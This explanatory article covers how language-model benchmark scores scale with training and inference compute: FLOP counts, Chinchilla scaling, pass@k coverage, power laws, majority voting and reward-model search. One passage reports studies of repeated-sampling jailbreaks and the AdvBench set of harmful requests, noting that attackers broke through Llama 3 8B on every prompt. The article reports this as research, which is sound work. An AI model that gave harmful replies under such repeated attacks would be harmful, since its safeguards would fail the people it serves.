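# How benchmark accuracy depends on training compute and inference compute in language models

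## The two budgets and how they are measured

A language model is a program that continues text, and a benchmark is a fixed set of questions researchers use to grade it. The share of questions a model answers correctly depends on both training compute and inference compute. Training compute is the computation used to produce the model, once, before anyone uses it. Inference compute is the computation used to answer each question, and whoever runs the model can change the amount from one question to the next.

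A single model can therefore have many scores on one test. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports results for two models that anyone can download, each tested at low, medium and high reasoning effort. A short phrase in the instructions sets the effort, and at higher settings the same model writes a longer chain of reasoning before it answers. On the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for secondary-school students, the larger model scored 50.4% at low effort, 80.0% at medium and 92.5% at high. The smaller one scored 37.1%, 72.1% and 91.7%. The larger model did better at each setting, but comparing its medium-effort score with the smaller model's high-effort score would make the smaller one look better at mathematics, even though its training took only a little over a tenth as many hours of chip time.

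### Counting operations

Models read and write text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A model's parameters, or weights, are the billions of numbers that determine which token it produces next. Training begins with pretraining, in which the model predicts the next token across a very large body of text and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct tokens more likely. Reinforcement learning usually follows, in which the model attempts problems, a grader scores the attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The unit for all this computation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers.

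*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gave the operation count that most later work uses. In the forward pass, a model processes a token by multiplying each parameter by an incoming number and adding the product to a running sum. That makes two operations per parameter, or 2N per token for a model with N parameters. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change and takes about 4N operations per token. *CWM* (2025), a report on a code-writing model, attributes the doubling to the need for gradients for both the weights and their inputs. The total is about 6N operations per training token, or 6ND for D tokens. Reinforcement learning takes more operations per token, since the model must also generate the attempts it learns from.

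Training a model with N = 10 billion parameters on D = 1 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²² FLOP. Generating one answer of 10,000 tokens takes 2 × 10¹⁰ × 10⁴ = 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, so training uses as much compute as 300 million such answers. A benchmark of 500 questions, with one answer each, takes 10¹⁷ FLOP. Even with a thousand answers per question, the benchmark would use only 1/600 of the training compute, which is why researchers can multiply inference compute by factors that would be infeasible in training.

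Doubling the parameter count N to 20 billion doubles both training and inference compute, because every token passes through the parameters in both cases. Training compute also doubles if the number of training tokens D doubles, but inference compute stays the same.

Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only some of their parameters. For these models, N in both approximations should count only the active parameters. The larger of OpenAI's two models has 116.8 billion parameters but uses 5.1 billion per token; the smaller has 20.9 billion and uses 3.6 billion. The larger model therefore needs about 1.4 times as much compute per token, although it has 5.6 times as many parameters.

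The 2N figure also omits most of the compute used by attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the earlier ones. Kaplan and colleagues give the missing term as 2 × layers × context length × width, where width is the number of values that represent one token inside the model. They dropped it because their texts were only 1,024 tokens long. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on GPT-3, also dropped it because attention typically took less than 10% of the total compute. The term becomes significant when models reason at length. For a 10-billion-parameter model, which might have 48 layers and a width of 4,096, the same formula adds about 20% to the compute for a 10,000-token answer and about 200% for a 100,000-token answer. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) writes the correction as a factor that grows with context length and shrinks with model size, so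 2N is least accurate for small models that produce long reasoning.

### Dividing the training budget between size and data

A fixed training budget allows either a large model trained on few tokens or a smaller model trained on many. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models to find the best split. In one experiment they fixed nine budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. Within each budget they trained models of many sizes, giving the smaller ones more tokens to keep total compute the same. When they plotted error against model size, each budget produced a U-shaped curve, and its lowest point marked the best size for that budget. They found that model size and training data should grow in nearly equal proportion. The estimated optimum is about 20 billion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters and 205 to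 220 billion, depending on the method, for one with 10 billion.

The Chinchilla rule, from Hoffmann and colleagues, is to use about 20 training tokens per parameter. It is named after the model they trained to test it, which had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. Chinchilla took as much compute to train as the earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%, and because it was a quarter of the size, it also needed much less compute to run. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended using extra compute mostly for larger models: for ten times the compute, 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to the earlier team's use of one training schedule for all models, which made training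 on less data look worse than it is.

They also fitted a formula to all their runs:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. A/N^α is the penalty for a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the penalty for limited training data. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For the example model with 10 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens, the predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.16 + 0.18 = 2.03. A budget is well divided when a 1% increase in N would lower the loss by as much as a 1% increase in D, which happens when αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

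The example model has 100 tokens per parameter, five times the rule's ratio, which researchers call overtraining. The rule would put the same 6 × 10²² FLOP into about 22 billion parameters and 450 billion tokens. But the original constants give that model a loss of 2.04, no better than the example model's. The fitted formula gives smaller optimal models than the team's other two methods, and its optimum for 10 billion parameters is 410 billion tokens. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication, refitted the formula and, with all runs included, obtained E = 1.89, A = 463, B = 12,530, α = 0.345 and β = 0.452. Those constants put the optimum at 25.6 tokens per parameter and give the 22-billion model a slightly lower loss than the example model, 2.08 against 2.10.

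The optimal ratio of tokens to parameters is more robust than the constants used to derive it. In the replication, the constant B has a standard error of 61,650, about five times its estimated value. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) nonetheless found an optimum near 20 tokens per parameter under three different ways of counting the original models' parameters. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the usual fitting procedure, which starts a numerical search from 4,500 combinations of the five constants and keeps the best result, because some searches can settle on a poor fit.

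With either set of constants, the two models differ in loss by no more than about 0.02, but the 10-billion-parameter model uses less than half as many FLOP to generate each token. A developer who expects many questions may well prefer it. The difference in loss doesn't show how much the models would differ in accuracy, because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) points out, loss can fall smoothly while a score with a pass mark changes abruptly.

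### Spending inference compute, and measuring it

After training, there are three broad ways to use more compute on a question. The model can produce several independent answers, from which some procedure picks one. It can write one longer answer, with more reasoning before the conclusion. Or it can search or act with feedback, trying a step, receiving a result from a program, a tool or a scoring model, and continuing from there. The compute for k answers of T tokens each is about 2NkT, whether the tokens form many short answers or a few long ones. Elapsed time differs because separate answers can be generated in parallel, while the tokens within each answer must be generated in order. Feedback requires additional compute because the model must read every result and something has to run the tests or score the steps.

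FLOP is the only unit that puts training and inference on the same scale, but calculating it requires N, which the developers of many leading models keep secret. *GPT-6 Astra*, a page from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, covers a September 2026 OpenAI model whose size OpenAI has not disclosed. An outsider can still measure the following over Artificial Analysis' whole index of test tasks.

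| Effort setting | Index score | Output tokens, all tasks | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 10.3 million | 3.1 |
| Medium | 52 | 18.2 million | 6.6 |
| High | 55 | 25.6 million | 8.0 |
| Xhigh | 55 | 32.3 million | 9.4 |
| Max | 57 | 54.3 million | 19.2 |

Token counts work well for comparing runs of the same model but are misleading for comparing different models, because a model with 100 billion active parameters uses ten times as many FLOP per token as one with 10 billion. Many counts also omit input tokens, which add substantial compute when tools return long results.

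Dollar cost partly reflects model size, but it also reflects the seller's margin and discounts. When GPT-6 Astra came out, Artificial Analysis (2026) found it level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the index. Astra used 27,000 output tokens per task against Fable's 78,000 (35% as many), but cost $3.26 per task against $7.63 (43% as much). Cost per task also depends on the tasks. On a later version of the index, the same model at the same setting cost $6.24.

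Users notice elapsed time, but it depends on the hardware, how many other users share it and how much of the work runs in parallel. A system that draws a hundred answers at once may therefore seem no slower than one that draws a single answer. Chip-hours account for parallel work but don't show how much of each chip's capacity a run used. OpenAI reports training compute for its larger open model this way, as 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100.

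### Reading a logarithmic axis

Charts of accuracy against compute usually have a logarithmic horizontal axis, so the step from 1,000 tokens to 10,000 is as wide as the step from 10,000 to 100,000. A straight line on such a chart, called a log-linear curve, means that accuracy rises by the same number of points each time compute grows by the same factor. At 10 points per tenfold increase, going from 50% to 80% takes 1,000 times the compute. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) warns that such lines look like steady progress even though the compute needed for each further point grows exponentially. Running a model up to thousands of times and keeping the best result gives much the same line between about 20% and 80%, so a straight line alone is not evidence that a method is efficient.

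The line also cannot stay straight indefinitely, because accuracy must lie between 0% and 100%. At 10 points per tenfold increase in the budget, a model at 50% would reach 100% after five increases and 110% after six, and enough decreases would take it below zero. The real curve must therefore flatten at both ends, forming an S. At very small budgets, the model can solve almost none of the questions. In the middle range, each multiplication of the budget lets it solve another group of them, and near the top only a few hard questions remain. In one simple curve of this kind, the odds of a correct answer triple with every tenfold increase, so accuracy rises from 50% to 75%, 90%, 96% and 99%. The curve may also plateau well below 100% if the method cannot solve some of the questions at any budget.

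GPT-6 Astra's scores flatten in this way. From low to medium effort the index rises by about 11 points per doubling of output tokens, from medium to high by about 6, and from high to max by about 2. (The scores are whole numbers, so these rates are rough.)

A better method can shift such a curve to the left, so that every score takes less compute by a constant factor. It can also make the slope steeper or raise the plateau, which Forethought regards as larger advances. A simple calculation supports this view for slope. If the score rises by 20 points per tenfold increase in compute instead of 10, going from 50% to 80% takes about 32 times the compute instead of 1,000 times.

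### Accuracy as a surface

Accuracy can be plotted as a surface above a plane whose axes are training compute and inference compute. Most published charts are slices through this surface. Varying the inference compute of one trained model gives a curve like Astra's, while comparing models with different amounts of training at a fixed inference budget gives a training curve. A slice at constant accuracy gives an iso-accuracy curve, which joins all pairs of budgets that reach the same score, like a contour line on a map. This curve shows the exchange rate, the factor by which inference compute must rise to keep the same score when a developer cuts training compute tenfold.

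The two budgets are enough to describe performance only if everything else stays fixed. The 10-billion and 22-billion models above used the same training compute but need different amounts of compute per token at inference. Zhao therefore writes deployed performance as a function of N, D and the inference procedure as well as the two budgets. The benefit of increasing one budget also depends on the size of the other. In Zhao's account, extra samples help a middling model most, because a weak model mostly repeats its failures and a strong one has little room to improve. This account is qualitative, and Zhao gives no measurements to support it.

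The contours also differ between benchmarks. At high effort, OpenAI's two open models score nearly the same on AIME, at 92.5% and 91.7%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, raising the effort from low to high added 15 points to the smaller model's score, but at 71.5% it was still below the larger model's 73.1% at medium effort. OpenAI attributes the smaller model's lag on such knowledge-heavy tests to its size. Longer reasoning can rarely supply a fact that the parameters do not hold, so if a question depends on such a fact, even unlimited inference compute may not make up for the missing training.

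## Drawing many answers: how coverage grows

The simplest way to use more inference compute is to ask a model the same question many times. A model picks each token partly at random, so its attempts differ, and one may be right even if most are wrong. Pass@k, also called coverage, is the share of questions on which at least one of k independent attempts is correct. Where a proof checker or a set of tests can recognise a correct answer, coverage is also the score a user would get. Otherwise, coverage is an upper limit on that score, because the user still needs a way to pick the right answer from the k attempts.

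### From one question to a benchmark

Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability p on each attempt. It fails once with probability 1 − p, and if the attempts are independent it fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. So for one question:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, show three programming problems that their model, Codex, solved with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 on a single attempt. Ten attempts would almost certainly solve the first problem and would solve the second about 84% of the time. The third would have only a 5% chance of being solved after ten attempts and a 39% chance after a hundred.

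A benchmark's coverage is the average of this formula over all its questions, each with its own p. Two benchmarks with the same average p can therefore have different coverage. If a benchmark has two questions, one with p = 0.5 and the other with p = 0.01, the average score on one attempt is 25.5%. After ten attempts the model has almost certainly solved the easy question but has only about a 10% chance of having solved the hard one, so coverage is about 55%. After a hundred attempts it is about 82%. If both questions had p = 0.255, the average score on one attempt would be the same, but coverage would reach about 95% after ten attempts.

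Real benchmarks behave like the two-question example. Codex solved 28.8% of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, with one attempt each. If p had been 0.288 on every problem, ten attempts at each would have covered 97% of them, but Chen and colleagues found that a hundred attempts covered only 70.2%.

Coverage also depends on temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred. A high temperature makes the attempts more varied, which helps when only one of them has to be right. A curve measured at one fixed temperature therefore understates the coverage the model could reach for some numbers of attempts.

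### Estimating coverage from a pool of answers

Researchers could measure pass@k by drawing exactly k answers per question and checking whether any is correct, but the result would vary a lot from one run to the next. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number n, count the correct answers c, and compute for each question:

estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n, so the fraction is the share of groups of k answers that contain no correct one. If one of ten answers is correct and k = 5, 126 of the 252 possible groups do not contain the correct answer, so the estimate is 50%.

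Substituting the observed success rate, c/n, for p in 1 − (1 − p)^k underestimates coverage on average. In this example it gives 41%. The substitution amounts to drawing from the pool with replacement, so the same wrong answer can come up twice. Chen and colleagues found that some underestimation remained even when n was more than five times k. Their formula is right on average for any n of at least k. They used n = 200 for values of k up to 100.

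### Ten thousand attempts per question

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) is the founding study of how coverage grows over a wide range of k. It used 128 problems each from GSM8K (school arithmetic) and MATH (harder word problems), and 130 from MiniF2F-MATH, which asks for formal proofs that a computer can check. It also used competitive programming problems from CodeContests and bugs in real software projects from SWE-bench Lite. The models were Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion parameters), Gemma (2 and 7 billion), eight Pythia models from 70 million to 12 billion, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct for SWE-bench Lite. The team drew 10,000 attempts per problem, except on SWE-bench Lite, where they stopped at 250 to save money because each attempt is a whole session of reading and editing files.

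| Benchmark | Model | Coverage, 1 attempt | Coverage, most attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 15.9% | 56% (250) |
| MATH | Pythia, 160 million | 0.27% | 57% (10,000) |
| CodeContests | Gemma, 2 billion | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000) |
| CodeContests | All Pythia models | 0% | 0% (10,000) |

With enough attempts per problem, DeepSeek's model solved 56% of SWE-bench Lite, more than the 43% solved by the best single-attempt system at the time. The comparison favours repeated sampling, because the single-attempt system had to commit to one answer, while a problem counted as solved for DeepSeek's model if any attempt passed the benchmark's own tests. Those tests gave inconsistent results for the same code on 11.3% of the problems, so a faulty repair could pass by chance. Brown and colleagues got similar results when they excluded those problems.

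Lucky guesses are a bigger worry in the mathematics results, because GSM8K and MATH are graded only on the final answer. The team read 105 chains of reasoning that had led Llama 3 8B to correct answers on GSM8K and judged over 90% of them sound, but they did not do this for the small Pythia models. Many MATH answers are short numbers, and a model that guesses 10,000 times will get some right by chance, so the 57% for a 160-million-parameter model probably overstates its mathematical ability.

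Repeated sampling does not help every model. In principle, a model that gives every possible text some probability would solve every problem given unlimited attempts, but the Pythia models solved no CodeContests problems even with 10,000 attempts per problem. Brown and colleagues suspect that these models saw too little code in training.

For most of the other combinations, one formula fitted the coverage curve well. Written with positive constants s and a, it is:

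coverage ≈ exp(−s · k^(−a))

With one attempt, coverage is e^(−s). As k grows, the exponent shrinks towards zero and coverage approaches 100%, at a speed that depends on a. Over several orders of magnitude, the Llama and Gemma curves were close to log-linear. The fit was visibly poor for Llama 3 8B on MiniF2F-MATH, and Brown and colleagues describe their formula as less exact than the scaling laws for training. The formula also cannot represent a plateau below 100%.

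### What more training does to the curve

Brown and colleagues plotted coverage against the number of attempts, k, for models of one family on the same task. With k on a logarithmic axis, the curves looked like copies of one S-shape shifted sideways. A larger model needed fewer attempts to reach any given coverage, by roughly the same factor at every level.

When the success probability p is small, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−pk), which depends only on the product of p and k. Doubling p on every hard question therefore has the same effect as doubling the number of attempts. If the curves really are shifted copies of each other, extra training multiplies the success probability of all the hard questions by about the same factor. The iso-accuracy curves for different scores would then be parallel on logarithmic axes, and the exchange rate between training and inference compute would be the same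 at every score.

The shift is only approximate, though. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) fitted the formula to the Pythia results on MATH and found that *a* rises steadily with model size. The last two columns below follow from the paper's fitted constants.

| Pythia model | Exponent a | Attempts for 10% coverage | Attempts for 50% coverage |
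|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.194 | 620 | 300,000 |
| 160 million | 0.280 | 43 | 3,100 |
| 1 billion | 0.315 | 15 | 700 |
| 12 billion | 0.370 | 5 | 120 |

The Pythia models all trained on about 300 billion tokens, so the 12-billion-parameter model took roughly 75 times as much training compute as the 160-million-parameter model. The smaller model needs about 9 times as many attempts as the larger one to reach 10% coverage, and about 25 times as many to reach 50%. If the coverage curve only shifted, these two factors would be equal. In this family, then, more training compute moves the curve to the left and also makes it steeper.

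Small models also use less compute per attempt. If answers are equally long, an attempt from the 160-million-parameter model takes about 1/75 as much compute as one from the 12-billion model, so the smaller model would reach 50% coverage with about a third of the inference compute. The 70-million model would need about 14 times as much as the 12-billion model, but that assumes 300,000 attempts, an extrapolation far beyond the 10,000 that Brown and colleagues drew. Lucky guesses also make the models look better in these figures than they are, especially the small ones.

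Brown and colleagues also compared the two Llama 3 models at equal inference compute. The 8-billion-parameter model always had higher coverage than the 70-billion-parameter one on GSM8K, MATH and MiniF2F-MATH, while the larger model was almost always ahead on CodeContests. Sampling a weaker model several times can also be cheaper than sampling a stronger one once. Five attempts by DeepSeek's model at every SWE-bench Lite problem cost $10.80 in total at 2024 prices and covered 29.6% of the problems. In the same software framework, one attempt per problem by GPT-4o cost $39 and solved 24.0%, and one by Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $51 and solved 26.7%.

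### Why the whole benchmark improves so slowly

On a single question, the chance of having no correct answer falls exponentially with the number of attempts. With p = 0.1, it is 35% after ten attempts and 0.003% after a hundred. For a whole benchmark, the formula gives a much slower decline. Once coverage is high, −ln(coverage) is almost equal to the share of unsolved questions, so that share falls as the power law k^(−a). With a = 0.3, going from 100 attempts to 1,000 halves this share, and going to 10,000 halves it again.

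Schaeffer and colleagues set out to explain how a benchmark can follow a power law when every question in it follows an exponential. They first checked for the exponentials in the Pythia results on 128 MATH problems and in jailbreaking experiments, which used 159 prompts designed to elicit harmful replies from commercial models and counted a harmful reply as a success. On each problem and prompt, the failure rate fell exponentially with the number of attempts.

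The power law arises because questions vary widely in difficulty. After k attempts, the unsolved questions are mostly those with p, the chance of success on a single attempt, below about 1/k. Going from 100 to 1,000 attempts solves most questions with p between 0.001 and 0.01, but few of those with p near 0.0001. If the benchmark has enough questions at each of these levels, every tenfold increase in k solves a similar fraction of the remaining questions.

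A Beta distribution makes this exact. It is a flexible family of distributions for a quantity between 0 and 1, with density

f(p) = p^(a−1) (1 − p)^(b−1) / B(a, b)

where B(a, b) is the constant that makes the total probability 1. A value of a below 1 piles questions up near p = 0. The expected share of unsolved questions after k attempts is the average of (1 − p)^k over this density. Multiplying the density by (1 − p)^k only raises the exponent of (1 − p) from b − 1 to b + k − 1, so the integral is another B:

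unsolved share = B(a, b + k) / B(a, b) ≈ [Γ(a + b) / Γ(b)] · k^(−a) for large k

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The parameter b affects just the constant in front, so the speed of the decline depends only on a, which describes how densely the questions cluster near p = 0.

With a = 0.3 and b = 1, the average p is 0.23, and the unsolved share develops as follows.

| Attempts k | Unsolved | Coverage | Share of questions with p below 1/k |
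|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 23% | 100% |
| 10 | 44% | 56% | 50% |
| 100 | 23% | 77% | 25% |
| 1,000 | 11% | 89% | 13% |
| 10,000 | 6% | 94% | 6% |

For large k, the share of questions still unsolved after k answers closely follows the share whose probability p of being solved by a single answer is below 1/k. Coverage rises by 33, 21, 12 and then 5 percentage points, so this curve flattens on a logarithmic axis even though nothing limits it below 100%.

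Schaeffer and colleagues prove more generally that, under mild conditions, the benchmark's failure rate follows a power law with exponent a if and only if the density of p near zero behaves like p^(a−1). The rest of the distribution doesn't matter at large k. If every question has the same p, or if even the hardest has p well above zero, the benchmark's failure rate falls exponentially, as it does for a single question. This explains an exception in the jailbreaking data. The failure rate of attacks on Llama 3 8B fell faster than any power law because the attackers broke through on every prompt within their budget, leaving no group of very resistant prompts.

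A real benchmark has a finite number of questions, so the power law can hold only over a range. With enough attempts, only the hardest question is left. If its p is above zero, the failure rate then falls exponentially, and if its p is zero, coverage stops rising. Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that benchmarks so often have the required spread because designers deliberately mix difficulties, or because researchers are more likely to write about results that show a clear power law.

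*A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (Levi, 2024) had already derived the same power law from a different starting point. In Levi's model, training has stored the correct answer to every question, but retrieving it takes steps that can go wrong, so each question has its own probability of failure on each attempt. Levi draws these probabilities from a Beta distribution, which leads to the same integral. Fitting the model to the data from Brown and colleagues gives an exponent of about 0.35, and the other parameter implies that a single attempt fails 85% to 98% of the time on average. Because real language models have not stored every answer, Levi also multiplies coverage by a ceiling, so the curve can level off below 100%.

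Levi offers a second explanation, which doesn't require questions to vary in difficulty. If attempts at a question resemble one another, each new attempt adds less than an independent one would, so the effective number of attempts grows more slowly than k. This explanation fits the coverage curves about as well at large k, so the two can't be distinguished from the curves alone. They can be distinguished using the single-question results of Schaeffer and colleagues, which favour varying difficulty because the failure rate on each question falls as fast as independence predicts. Levi's experiment used a small network that reconstructs pictures of clothing. It shows that the same curves can arise in another kind of generative model, but it isn't evidence that language models fail by misremembering.

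Levi's paper also converts attempts into compute. A system that draws many answers needs to process the prompt only once, so the total compute for k attempts is F × (prompt tokens + k × answer tokens), where F is the compute per token. For a prompt of 10,000 tokens and answers of 1,000 tokens, a hundred attempts use only ten times as much compute as one. With long prompts, coverage therefore rises more steeply at first when plotted against inference compute than against k.

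### Predicting many attempts from a few

Making ten thousand attempts per question takes a lot of compute, so researchers often measure coverage at small k and extrapolate. They usually estimate pass@k for every k up to the number of samples per question, plot −ln(coverage) against k on logarithmic axes, and extend a straight line. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, give several reasons why this method fails.

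The coverage estimates for different k are strongly correlated because they come from the same answers, and some are much noisier than others, but ordinary regression treats them as independent and equally reliable. Coverage on the benchmark also may not follow a power law at all.

Even if the share of questions left unsolved after k attempts eventually follows a power law, that law may not be visible at small k. Suppose the unsolved share is 0.8/k^0.5 + 0.1/k^0.1. The first term is larger at small k, but the second shrinks more slowly and eventually exceeds it. Extending a straight line on log-log axes through the values at k = 1 and k = 10 gives an unsolved share of 1.7% after 10,000 attempts, while the formula gives 4.8%.

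All this stems from a lack of information about the hardest questions. Ten attempts at a question with p = 0.01 all fail 90% of the time, and the question then looks the same as one with p = 0.0001. After 1,000 attempts, the model would almost certainly have solved the first question but would have only a 10% chance of having solved the second.

Schaeffer and colleagues had proposed fitting a distribution to the success rates and computing coverage from that. On artificial data with a known exponent, their method's relative error was about one-tenth that of the straight line. However, the method sorts the observed rates into bins, and Kazdan and colleagues found that this exaggerates the number of very hard questions. As a result, the method consistently underestimates coverage at large k.

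Their replacement fits a single Beta distribution directly to the number of attempts and successes on each question, choosing the distribution that makes all these counts most likely. The prediction is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k over that distribution. A question with no successes needs no special treatment, and questions can have different numbers of attempts.

The second part of the proposal uses that freedom. Attempts at easy questions add almost no information about coverage at large k, where it hardly matters whether p is 0.25 or 0.75. The method therefore always samples next from the question with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties in favor of the one with the fewest attempts.

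Kazdan and colleagues tested the combination on MATH, CodeContests and AdvBench (a set of harmful requests), with 100 to 200 problems from each and 10,000 recorded attempts per problem. From small subsets of these attempts, they predicted coverage for k between 10 and 1,000. Their predictions came closest to the true coverage across models and datasets, while the straight-line method often predicted coverage above 100%. They could not isolate the sampling rule's contribution on the real data, but on artificial data it helped a great deal when a few very hard questions were mixed with many easy ones.

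The method assumes that attempts are independent, so it doesn't apply to systems that learn from earlier failures. Its estimate can also stay wrong no matter how many samples it gets if the true distribution of difficulty doesn't resemble a Beta distribution. In particular, a Beta distribution puts no questions at exactly p = 0, so the method always predicts that coverage will eventually reach 100%.

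Results on harder problems make that prediction doubtful. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) reports 32 runs of GPT-5 on 290 mathematics problems whose answers are hard to guess. Coverage rose from 29% with one run to 46% with 32, but the gain per doubling shrank from 5.4 points to 1.5. Gains would also shrink under a power law, but each doubling would solve the same fraction of the problems still unsolved. Here the first doubling solved 8% of them and the last only 2.5%.

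Epoch AI then picked ten problems that no run had solved and gave GPT-5 another hundred attempts at each. All 1,000 attempts failed, which suggests that the average p on these problems was below about 0.3%, though it could still have been above zero. Epoch AI points out that if a problem has ten steps and the model has a 50% chance of getting each one right, it would need about 709 attempts for an even chance of solving the problem.

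Switching systems solved problems that more attempts with the same system had not. ChatGPT Agent, which could search the web, reached 49% in 16 runs and solved 14 problems that no other system did, while the 32 GPT-5 runs solved only one such problem. Pooling every run of every model brought coverage to 57%. Later models have solved more of Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, ten runs of GPT-5.4 solved 38% of the 48 Tier 4 problems, or about 18 of the 20 that any model had solved by then.

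## Picking an answer and matching search to difficulty

Selected accuracy is the share of questions on which the submitted answer is correct. It often stops rising long before coverage does. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an example from the 10,000 attempts per problem that Brown and colleagues published. On average, 27% of Llama 3 8B's attempts at a MATH problem were correct, and coverage reached 98%, but submitting the most common answer got only about 43% of the problems right.

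### Majority voting

Majority voting requires no second model. A program counts how many of the k attempts reach each final answer and submits the most common one. A correct answer that appears in only 20% of attempts still wins if the wrong answers are so scattered that each appears less often.

Voting fails when the model makes one particular mistake more often than it gets the answer right. Suppose a benchmark has two questions, and on each the model gives either the correct answer or one wrong answer. It is right 60% of the time on question A and 40% of the time on question B.

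| Answers drawn | Vote correct on A | Vote correct on B | Selected accuracy | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | 50% | 86% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% | 50% | 99.8% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 50% | 100% |

More votes make the outcome more certain, whether it is right or wrong. With 101 answers, the model is almost always right on A and almost always wrong on B, so selected accuracy stays at 50%.

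Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) prove in *Inference Scaling Laws* that, as the number of answers n grows, the accuracy of voting approaches the share of questions on which the correct answer is the model's most likely one. On each question, the chance that the vote does not pick the most likely answer is at most a constant times exp(−nδ²/2), where δ is the difference in probability between the two most likely answers. Voting accuracy therefore levels off quickly, except on questions where the top two answers are nearly tied, because halving δ quadruples the number of votes needed to guarantee the same bound.

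A second model can help on questions like B. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) compares voting with a trained verifier on problems where some of 32 attempts were right and some wrong. When most attempts were right, voting was nearly perfect and the verifier added nothing. But across all the problems with mixed results from Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, voting chose a wrong answer 24.7% of the time and the verifier 3.1%.

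### Scoring answers with a reward model

A verifier is anything that judges candidate answers, such as unit tests, a proof checker or a reward model. A reward model is a language model trained to score a candidate answer to a question by estimating how likely it is to be correct. An outcome reward model gives one score to the whole answer, while a process reward model scores every step of the reasoning.

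In best-of-N, the model attempts the question N times and the system submits the attempt with the highest score. Weighted voting adds up the scores of all attempts that reach the same answer and submits the answer with the highest total. On question B above, suppose the reward model gives correct attempts an average score of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.5. Each attempt then adds an average of 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 to the correct answer's total and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 to the wrong answer's, so the correct answer wins once there are enough attempts. If wrong attempts had an average score of 0.6, the wrong answer would gain 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 per attempt and win instead.

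Iyengar shows that as N grows, the accuracy of best-of-N approaches a different limit, the share of correct answers among those the reward model scores highest. If the reward model badly overrates one wrong answer in a thousand, the error hardly matters with four attempts, but with ten thousand the system will almost certainly find such an answer and submit it. Choosing by reward model can therefore be less accurate than a plain vote. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports that voting scored 86.8% on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. Choosing the answer rated highest by Skywork, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, scored 83.0% to 85.8%, depending on the method of combining step scores. With another reward model of the same size, from the Qwen2.5-Math series, the two methods were about equal.

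Scoring also takes compute. If the generating model has N parameters and the reward model has V, writing a token takes about 2N operations and reading it for scoring takes another 2V. Scoring therefore multiplies inference compute by about 1 + V/N. A reward model the same size as the generator doubles inference compute, and one ten times as large raises it elevenfold. A verifier that writes out reasoning before judging uses even more compute. Unit tests and proof checkers usually need very little by comparison.

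### Searching step by step

Best-of-N completes every attempt, including those that go wrong in the first line. Guided search uses a process reward model to drop bad attempts early. In beam search with a budget of 16 and a width of 4, the language model writes 16 possible first steps and the reward model scores them. The program keeps the best four, the language model writes four continuations of each, and the cycle repeats until the solutions are complete. Best-of-N or weighted voting then picks one of the finished answers.

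Lookahead search is a version that uses more compute. To judge a step, it has the language model write a few more steps and uses the reward model's score at the end of them. Monte Carlo tree search, which is also used in programs that play board games, likewise explores many continuations to estimate how good a step is, but most of them never become candidate answers.

All these methods apply the reward model many times in each solution, so its errors affect the reasoning itself. Liu and colleagues give an example in which the task is to find the smallest multiple of 30 that contains only the digits 0 and 2. They ran beam search twice with the same Llama model, using reward models trained on different data. One search ended after 890 tokens with 660, which is wrong because it contains a 6. The other took 2,419 tokens to reach the correct answer, 2220. Each reward model gave a score of 0.81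 to the final line of the solution it had guided.

### Matching the method to the question

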